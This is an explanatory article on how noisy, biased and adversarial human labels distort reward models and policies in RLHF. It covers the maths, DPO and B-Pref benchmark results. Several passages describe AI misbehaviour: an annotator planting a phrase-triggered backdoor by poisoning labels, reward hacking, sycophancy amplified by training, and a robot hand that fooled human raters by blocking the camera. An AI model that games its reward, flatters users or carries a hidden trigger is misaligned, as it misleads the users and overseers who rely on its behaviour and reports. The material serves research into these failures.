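# Noisy, biased and adversarial teachers in reinforcement learning from human feedback

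## How an agent learns a reward from a teacher's labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an agent or a language model on people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of a score that a programmer wrote. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit a 2017 paper with popularising the standard procedure, and describe RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. Whoever supplies the judgements is called the teacher, or the annotator when labelling data for a language model. Teachers misclick, share blind spots and occasionally lie. Because their judgements define the task, these errors can end up in the trained system's behaviour, and tracing how this happens requires some knowledge of the training process.

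### Why people judge behaviour at all

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step (for a simulated walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and picks an action (how hard to drive each joint). Its rule for choosing actions is called the policy, which in current systems is a neural network. Ordinarily the environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

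Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and they note that a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. This happens even on simple benchmarks. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained a simulated two-legged robot on the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they replaced the formula with 200 human judgements, the robot learned to use both legs.

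A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but can hardly show how a body with many joints and a very non-human shape should move. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't program or perform. They also find it easier to compare than to score. Christiano's team got more consistent answers when people chose between two clips than when they gave each clip a number.

### The training loop

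The 2017 method keeps two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes in a state and an action and puts out an estimated reward. Training then goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments out of the recorded behaviour, each a clip of one to two seconds, and shows them to the teacher.
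3. The teacher picks the better segment, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program throws away the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest as preference labels, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side.
4. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
5. The updated reward model goes back to step 1, the policy changes, and the new behaviour supplies new segments to compare.

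In practice the processes run at the same time and pass results to one another. Most of the teachers were contractors who worked from a short description of each task. The instructions for a hopping robot were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Teachers typically took three to five seconds to answer. The same robot learned to do backflips, which had no existing reward formula, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

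Two features of this set-up matter when labels are wrong. First, the teacher sees less than 1% of what the agent does, so the reward model scores nearly everything by extrapolating from a small sample. Second, human feedback is the agent's only guidance on what it ought to do, so only other labels can contradict a wrong one. Christiano and colleagues ensured this by blacking out the score display in their Atari games and hiding the end-of-episode signals that would have revealed a fall or a lost life.

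The teacher also has to keep providing labels throughout training. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, the policy later moved into situations that the labels didn't cover, and raising the predicted reward there led to odd results. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

### From choices to a reward

A preference label records which segment won but attaches no number to either. To get from choices to numbers, the method assumes that the teacher chooses as if each segment had a hidden total reward, and that the better segment wins more often the larger the gap. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the estimated rewards over all the steps of segment $A$. The chance that the teacher prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

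$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives segment $A$ a total of 2 and segment $B$ a total of 1. The predicted chance that the teacher picks $A$ is then $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

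Fitting the reward model means changing its parameters until the choices that teachers actually made become as probable as possible. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the teacher chose $A$, the reverse if the teacher chose $B$, and both are one half for a tie. For the pair above, a label in favour of $A$ adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. A label in favour of $B$ adds about 1.31, and the parameters shift to narrow the gap between the two segments or turn it round.

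The formula already allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts that a teacher will pick the slightly worse clip fairly often when the clips are close. But with a reward gap of 10, it puts the chance of the wrong choice at about 1 in 22,000, whereas real people press the wrong key at some steady rate however easy the question is. Christiano's team therefore assumed that teachers answer uniformly at random 10% of the time, which replaces $P$ by $0.9P + 0.05$. The prediction for the worked pair drops from 73% to 71%. No prediction can go above 95% or below 5%, so one misclick on an obvious pair can no longer produce an enormous loss.

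The method also used an ensemble, which comes up again in work on wrong labels. The researchers trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised outputs. The program asked the teacher to label the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking them at random.

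Many later experiments build on **PEBBLE**, the method behind the two-legged walker. It makes two changes to the loop. Before asking the teacher anything, the agent explores for a while, using a built-in reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. It then learns "off-policy", meaning that it reuses old experience instead of discarding it after each update. The rewards stored with that experience become outdated, so PEBBLE recomputes them all whenever the reward model changes. On three locomotion tasks, 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher (a program that labels segments from a known reward) were enough for PEBBLE to match an agent trained directly on that reward. The simulated teacher made no mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) criticised this assumption as unrealistic in *B-Pref*, which introduced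 a benchmark built around PEBBLE and the 2017 method.

### The same loss for language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to text. The language model is the policy, a prompt $x$ replaces the state, and a whole answer $y$ replaces the segment. Their annotators read a prompt with four continuations and picked the best.

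The best-known application is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and on each pair the reward model $r$ was trained with the loss

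$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This is the earlier Bradley-Terry loss with answers in place of segments. Even after screening and training, any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so another contractor would have labelled a good share of them differently. Ouyang and colleagues say the model mostly learned the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in general.

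In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ (β in most papers) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what annotators have judged.

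Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

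$Z(x)$ is far too expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

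Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among the method's advantages.

A label can move the model further when $\lambda$ is smaller. To express a reward gap of 1, the 73% case, the policy has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The step is also larger when the policy ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label. When labels are correct, this weighting focuses training on the model's mistakes, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. But the weighting can't distinguish a reversed label from a model's mistake, so a policy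 that ranks the answers correctly takes a larger step in the wrong direction.

### Praise and blame

Some teachers watch the agent and react to single actions with praise, blame or a number, instead of making comparisons. This is called evaluative feedback. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns to predict the teacher's reaction to each action and takes the action with the best prediction. People used it to train an agent to play Tetris.

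People don't use such a reaction as an ordinary reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had online participants train a virtual dog and rate every step from −50 to 50. The same step earned 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly until then, and −10.8 if it had behaved well, because participants were judging the action against what the dog usually did. The paper's algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of how much better or worse an action is than the current policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical lesson of this work is that human feedback is not a reward in the usual sense. So two opposite ratings of the same action don't necessarily mean that a teacher made an error.

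### Three ways for a teacher to be wrong

Casper and colleagues list teachers' careless mistakes, biased evaluators and deliberate poisoning of the data as separate problems. A reversed label looks the same in the dataset whichever of these produced it. The differences show up only across many labels, and they determine what can be done about the errors.

**Random noise** is error that doesn't depend on what is on the screen, such as when a tired annotator presses the left arrow key instead of the right. Collecting several labels for the same comparison helps. If three annotators each get 10% of labels wrong independently, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A rough estimate of the error rate is also enough to adjust the loss for these mistakes, as the 10% assumption above does.

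**Systematic bias** is error in a consistent direction, as when an examiner gives longer essays better marks regardless of their content. Adding examiners with the same habit only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Casper's team describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, because this looked like grasping on the screen. Every careful, honest viewer would have made the same mistake, so a vote among them would not have corrected it. A second camera angle might have helped. Correcting bias generally requires information that the biased labels lack, whether from a better view, a different group of teachers or a measurement of the bias itself.

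In **adversarial choice**, the teacher mislabels on purpose and chooses which labels to falsify. For example, an annotator can label honestly almost everywhere and lie only on answers that contain a particular phrase, so that the trained model misbehaves when the phrase appears. The overall error rate may then be tiny, and a correction tuned to that average would barely affect the attack. The false labels may not look unusual either, since the attacker can choose them to get past a filter. A defence therefore has to start from the worst case, which means assuming a maximum number of labels that an attacker could corrupt and bounding the damage whichever labels those are.

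## How wrong labels change the reward and the policy

### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose that a teacher who never slips would choose segment $A$ over segment $B$ with probability $p$. Now let accidents reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, regardless of what the segments show. A label for $A$ can then arise in two ways: the teacher prefers $A$ and the label survives, or the teacher prefers $B$ and the label flips. The probability of a label for $A$ is therefore

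$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If the true preference probability is $p = 0.9$ and labels are flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the observed preference probability is $q = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so error-free labels would produce a gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. The labels with flips produce a gap of $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$, so even with unlimited data the reward model learns less than half of the true gap.

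The reward model still gets the order right when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$, so $q$ and $p$ then lie on the same side of one half. When $\varepsilon$ is exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and above that the reward model learns the opposite of what the teacher wants.

Flips also make each label less informative. If an error-free teacher would choose $A$ 55% of the time, 400 labels put the observed share about two standard errors from an even split. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.4$, only 51% of labels favour $A$, and reaching the same confidence takes 10,000 labels. For near-even pairs, flips multiply the distance from an even split by $(1-2\varepsilon)$ and the information in each label by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

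| Flip rate | Observed share when $p = 0.9$ | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed for near-even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Flipped labels shrink the fitted reward gap more for clear preferences than for close ones. No fitted gap can exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2, however bad the worse option is. This also distorts the spacing between options. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by 2.20, and $B$ is better than $C$ by 2.20. At the same flip rate, fitting each of these pairs separately gives a gap of 1.05, which adds up to about 2.1, but fitting $A$ against $C$ directly gives only 1.34. No single set of rewards fits all three pairs. With equal numbers of labels for each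 pair, the best fit has a gap of about 0.82 between $A$ and $B$ and the same between $B$ and $C$. A loss function that includes the flip rate can undo this compression, as the 2017 method did by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

The flip rate probably varies between real comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the same two-step model, a Bradley-Terry choice followed by a possible reversal, but lets the chance of reversal depend on the content. The formula then holds for each pair with its own $\varepsilon$, and gaps shrink most where errors are most common. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), people disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts. The same paper estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, are noisy. If these were all random flips, near-even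 pairs would need about 20 times as many labels. But preferences have no objectively correct answers, so an estimate like this can easily count honest disagreement as error.

### What happens to language models

The derivation predicts that accuracy should hold up while reward gaps shrink, and *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found this in an experiment that trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average reward gap fell steadily with more swaps. But one model, built on the language model DeBERTa, still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%.

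Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine quality check would probably miss. But it also reversed about 11% of the model's preferences. Most of these reversals must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure, with some pairs going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, had earlier measured how label errors affect the policy. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs automatically from the larger model's scores, with error rates from 5% to 50%, and used DPO to train the smaller model on these labels.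 They measured success by how often the trained model's answer beat its answer from before DPO, according to the same scores.

On both tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding a helpful dialogue, the win rate fell faster as the error rate rose. Below an error rate of 30%, each further 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above one half, but did harm at 50%. The decline probably steepens because each label carries less information as noise rises. Losing some of that information changes little when labels are plentiful, but near 50% the labels carry almost none.

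Gao's team tried three kinds of error. One flipped labels at random, another made mistakes mainly on close pairs, and the last added random amounts to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so the researchers concluded that only the rate matters. That conclusion is too broad, because none of the errors favoured a recognisable feature of the answers, such as length, and so the experiment didn't test systematic bias.

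### Why bias does not average out

Suppose that 80% of labels are honest and the other 20% always go to the longer answer. When two answers are equally good, the honest labels split evenly, so the longer answer gets $0.4 + 0.2 = 60\%$ of the labels. The reward model learns a length bonus of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. After 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the longer answer's share runs from about 50% to 70%, so the bonus might still seem due to chance. After 10,000 labels, it runs from 59% to 61%. More data narrows the interval around 60% but does not move it towards 50%.

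A bias like this can also reverse the order of a pair, which random flips at a rate below one half never do. If honest teachers prefer the shorter answer with probability $p$, that answer gets $0.8p$ of the labels and loses the majority whenever $p$ is below 0.625. This can happen with only about one label in ten wrong, because if length is unrelated to quality, a label that follows length still agrees with the honest choice about half the time.

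Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on HH-RLHF with DPO, and flipped labels either at random or according to answer length, so as to create a preference for shorter answers. They then measured the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly:

| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
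|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of labels based on length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Results don't worsen steadily as the flip rate rises, so no single value deserves much weight, but every result with length-dependent flips is worse than every result with random flips.

Random errors can also become a bias inside the reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on purely random labels ranked answers by length. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe two causes that work together: annotations are noisy, and neural networks readily learn superficial features, such as length or phrasing, that happen to correlate with the preferred answers. A later section covers how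 far annotators themselves favour such features.

### How policy training adds to the harm

A policy trained on a reward model with a small bonus for length can favor long answers much more strongly than the labels did. The exact solution of the training objective, given earlier, multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the bonus is 0.41 and the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, with equal quality, the trained policy writes the long answer 60% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, the same share as in the labels. The share rises to 69% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 98% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

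The same calculation works for any feature. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. For small departures from the reference policy, the average of $g$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r) = \frac{m(1-m)}{\lambda}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $m$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that have the feature, and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of answers with and without it. The feature becomes more common if answers that have it earn more on average, even if it isn't the reason they earn more.

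*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs at the expense of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the covariance between the learned reward and a signal of agreement, measured under the original policy, determines the direction of the drift. The amplification occurs even when the analysis assumes a reward model with infinite data and a perfect optimizer, so it comes from the preferences in the labels, and collecting more of the same labels would not remove it. Real training does not meet these assumptions, but the sycophancy paper's experiments confirm the direction of the drift. Its proposed remedies remain theoretical.

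Random errors also do more harm once a policy trains on them. With a finite number of labels, the reward model rates some behaviours a little too high and others a little too low. Training then favours the behaviours with the highest scores, which are disproportionately overrated. If ten equally good behaviours have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top scorer is overrated by about 0.8 on average. With 1,000 such behaviours, the figure is about 1.6. So a more thorough search for reward finds larger errors, even though the errors average out to zero over all the behaviours. Researchers call the result reward hacking, where the score rises but the behaviour fails to improve or gets worse.

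A policy also moves into situations that the labels don't cover, as the Pong agent did in the 2017 experiments. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model is typically inaccurate in those situations. New labels correct overrated behaviour reasonably well, because a simulated robot keeps doing what earns a high score and the teacher can mark it down.

Labels that underrate a behaviour are harder to correct. If a few early labels wrongly penalise the crouch before a jump, the robot may stop crouching, and the teacher then sees no more crouches and can't correct the mistake. Casper's team describe this as a general problem of training the reward and policy networks together: the feedback data fills with features whose rewards are overestimated, while those with underestimated rewards disappear. New labels from the same teacher don't correct systematic bias. Testing the finished policy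 may not reveal the problem, because developers usually rely on human approval for the tests too.

A larger $\lambda$ limits the amplification, but because $\lambda$ divides the whole reward, it also weakens the part that is correct. Gao and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ generally did not reduce the harm from noisy labels and sometimes made the results worse.

### Why labels alone cannot separate values from errors

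A teacher who picks the longer of two answers 60% of the time may value detail or may be mistaking length for quality. The reward model should keep the preference for length in the first case and remove it in the second, but both cases produce the same labels, so more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function, meaning what the person wants, together with a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function at all is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three of the explanations that fit perfectly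 are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- Every action is exactly what the person wants.
- The person wants the opposite of every action and fails every time.

In the same way, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the flip formula, for example, a teacher with reward gap $d$ and flip rate 0.2 produces each label with the same probability as a teacher with reward gap $-d$ and flip rate 0.8. People choose the first explanation because they assume that teachers are right more often than wrong, but nothing in the labels supports that assumption.

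Armstrong and Mindermann considered preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when explanations compete. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into any of them. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies, which takes more information. Their argument that realistic explanations are more complex is informal, and they state it as a conjecture. The claim that reversing the reward adds little complexity is better supported, since two extra minus signs make a program hardly any longer.

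Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. People constantly make them, as when they judge that a friend has acted against their own interests. The Bradley-Terry model is one such assumption. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, where the fitted gaps didn't add up, someone who trusts Bradley-Terry and assumes a single flip rate below one half can work out that rate from the mismatch. Without these assumptions, they couldn't tell whether the labels contain errors or the teacher's actual preferences don't add up.

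### How wrong the assumed teacher can be

No model of a human teacher will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small error in the inferred reward or a disastrous one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where a person performs the task and the program infers the reward. Its results apply only indirectly to comparisons.

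Hong's team first proved a worst-case result. For any task with continuous actions and any recorded set of demonstrations, a person could exist whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet the program would infer a badly wrong reward, with a squared error in its parameters of more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Ordinary human biases don't line up with the recorded data like that, and the team consider the case unlikely in practice. It is more relevant to adversarial annotators, because they can choose which labels to falsify.

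Their second result is more encouraging. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's actual behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where the right-hand average runs over the situations that the person actually visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the reward's error. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Many natural biases satisfy this, but the paper includes a simple navigation task that doesn't.

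The researchers then tested simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how a vehicle moves, in small grid mazes and in the game Lunar Lander. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the program assumed near-perfect players, it inferred the wrong reward, and the error shrank as the researchers brought the assumed model closer to how people really played. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the only unknown in the Lunar Lander reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad, while a reward model for chatbot answers can be wrong in far more ways.

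The bound also guarantees little when the assumed model is far off. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference that uses the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that treats everyone as noisily rational, the usual assumption. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid maze, a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other reward is beyond that range. A program that assumes full foresight infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. A program that accounts for the short planning horizon would not infer this from the same walk.

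## Simulated teachers and the errors they make

Most experiments on wrong labels in control tasks use simulated teachers, which label segments according to a known reward. These teachers answer instantly, so researchers can repeat a training run ten times for every setting. The researchers also know which labels are wrong and how much true reward the trained policy earns, neither of which a real teacher could tell them.

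In B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the simulated teacher can make several kinds of error.

### One algorithm, six teachers

B-Pref's program receives segments $A$ and $B$, each $H$ steps long, and knows the true reward $r_t$ at every step. It then works through four steps:

1. If both segments earn less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no label, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
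2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks $A$ with the probability $P(A \succ B)$ given below.
4. It reverses its choice with probability $\varepsilon$.

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta V(A)}}{e^{\beta V(A)} + e^{\beta V(B)}}, \qquad V = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions, a rationality constant $\beta$ and a discount $\gamma$. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher $V$. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choice becomes certain. The discount $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

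Reward scales differ between tasks, so fixed thresholds would not work. Lee's team set them at 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a segment of that length, so the thresholds rise as the agent improves.

As an example, suppose $A$ has rewards (2.2, 0, 0) and $B$ has rewards (0, 0, 2), so $A$ is better by 0.2. Suppose also that the current policy averages 3 per segment, which puts the thresholds at 0.3. B-Pref's perfect teacher has $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at zero, and each of the other five changes one setting:

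| Teacher | Changed setting | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ("oracle") | none | always $A$ |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | $A$ 55% of the time |
| Mistake | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $A$ 90% of the time |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ at 10% of the average | always $A$ |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ at 10% of the average | tie |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | always $B$ |

The myopic teacher discounts the 2.2 twice, to $2.2 \times 0.81 \approx 1.78$, so it prefers the segment worth 2. The stochastic teacher prefers the segment worth 2.2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 55%. The skip teacher would discard this pair only once the policy averaged a reward of more than 22 per segment.

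The mistake teacher's errors are purely random. The stochastic teacher errs mainly on close pairs, and with a gap of 5 instead of 0.2 it would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Its error rate therefore depends on the scale of the task's rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, it would label the example pair correctly 88% of the time. Only the myopic teacher has a systematic bias, and it would label this pair wrong every time. None of the six teachers makes more mistakes on one recognisable kind of behaviour, such as a particular gait, so B-Pref leaves out most of what researchers mean by feature-dependent noise.

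Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate each effect. They concede that perhaps none of these teachers exactly matches real human behaviour, and suggest that others could combine the errors. A teacher with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would pick $A$ about 46% of the time. Later work, including *RIME* (2024), has reused the teachers without combining their errors.

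### What the errors do to training

In two of B-Pref's four tasks, a simulated robot learns to walk on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target. These tasks are easier than many real ones because the agents receive positions and speeds instead of camera images, and the true reward gives frequent guidance.

Lee's team compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method that uses a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave both methods the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing queries, and ran each ten times. For walking, they divided the true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. For the arm, they used the success rate. They averaged the middle half of the runs so that one outlier could not dominate.

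PEBBLE did better than the other method on most tasks, by a wide margin with the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers.

B-Pref presents these results as charts. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives figures for PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher, again over ten runs. Here a score of 1 matches training on the true reward, and each score is an average over the whole of training, so slow learning lowers it too:

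| Task (labels) | Perfect | Equal | Myopic | Stochastic | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (1,000) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped (2,000) | 0.94 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Button Press (20,000) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep Into (20,000) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Reversing one label in ten lowered PEBBLE's score on Quadruped by about 40%. PrefPPO's score fell by only about 20% in the same experiments, so the damage depends on the learning method as well as the labels.

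Extra labels did little to offset the mistakes. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels raised PEBBLE's Quadruped score from 0.54 to 0.94 with the perfect teacher, but only from 0.49 to 0.55 with the mistake teacher. By the earlier calculation, a 10% flip rate requires 1.6 times as many labels, yet here 2,000 labels with mistakes did no better than 500 perfect ones. The calculation covers close pairs, on which a teacher's answers vary even without flipped labels. The perfect teacher's answers never vary, so each flip destroys more information.

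The stochastic teacher hurt performance as much as the mistake teacher on Quadruped but not at all on Button Press. The scale of the rewards probably explains much of this contrast, since a teacher with $\beta = 1$ makes few errors when differences in reward are typically large.

The equal teacher beat the perfect one on Quadruped, even though its labels seem to carry less information. The lead in the table is less than two standard errors, but the equal teacher was also ahead at all five smaller budgets, from 50 to 1,000 labels. Lee's team found the same advantage on Quadruped, both for equal labels and for skipped queries. A likely reason is that a perfect teacher gives the same label whether one segment is better by 0.001 or by 100, which pushes the reward model to separate segments that hardly differ. A tie trains the model to give them similar rewards, and skipping removes comparisons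 between two failures.

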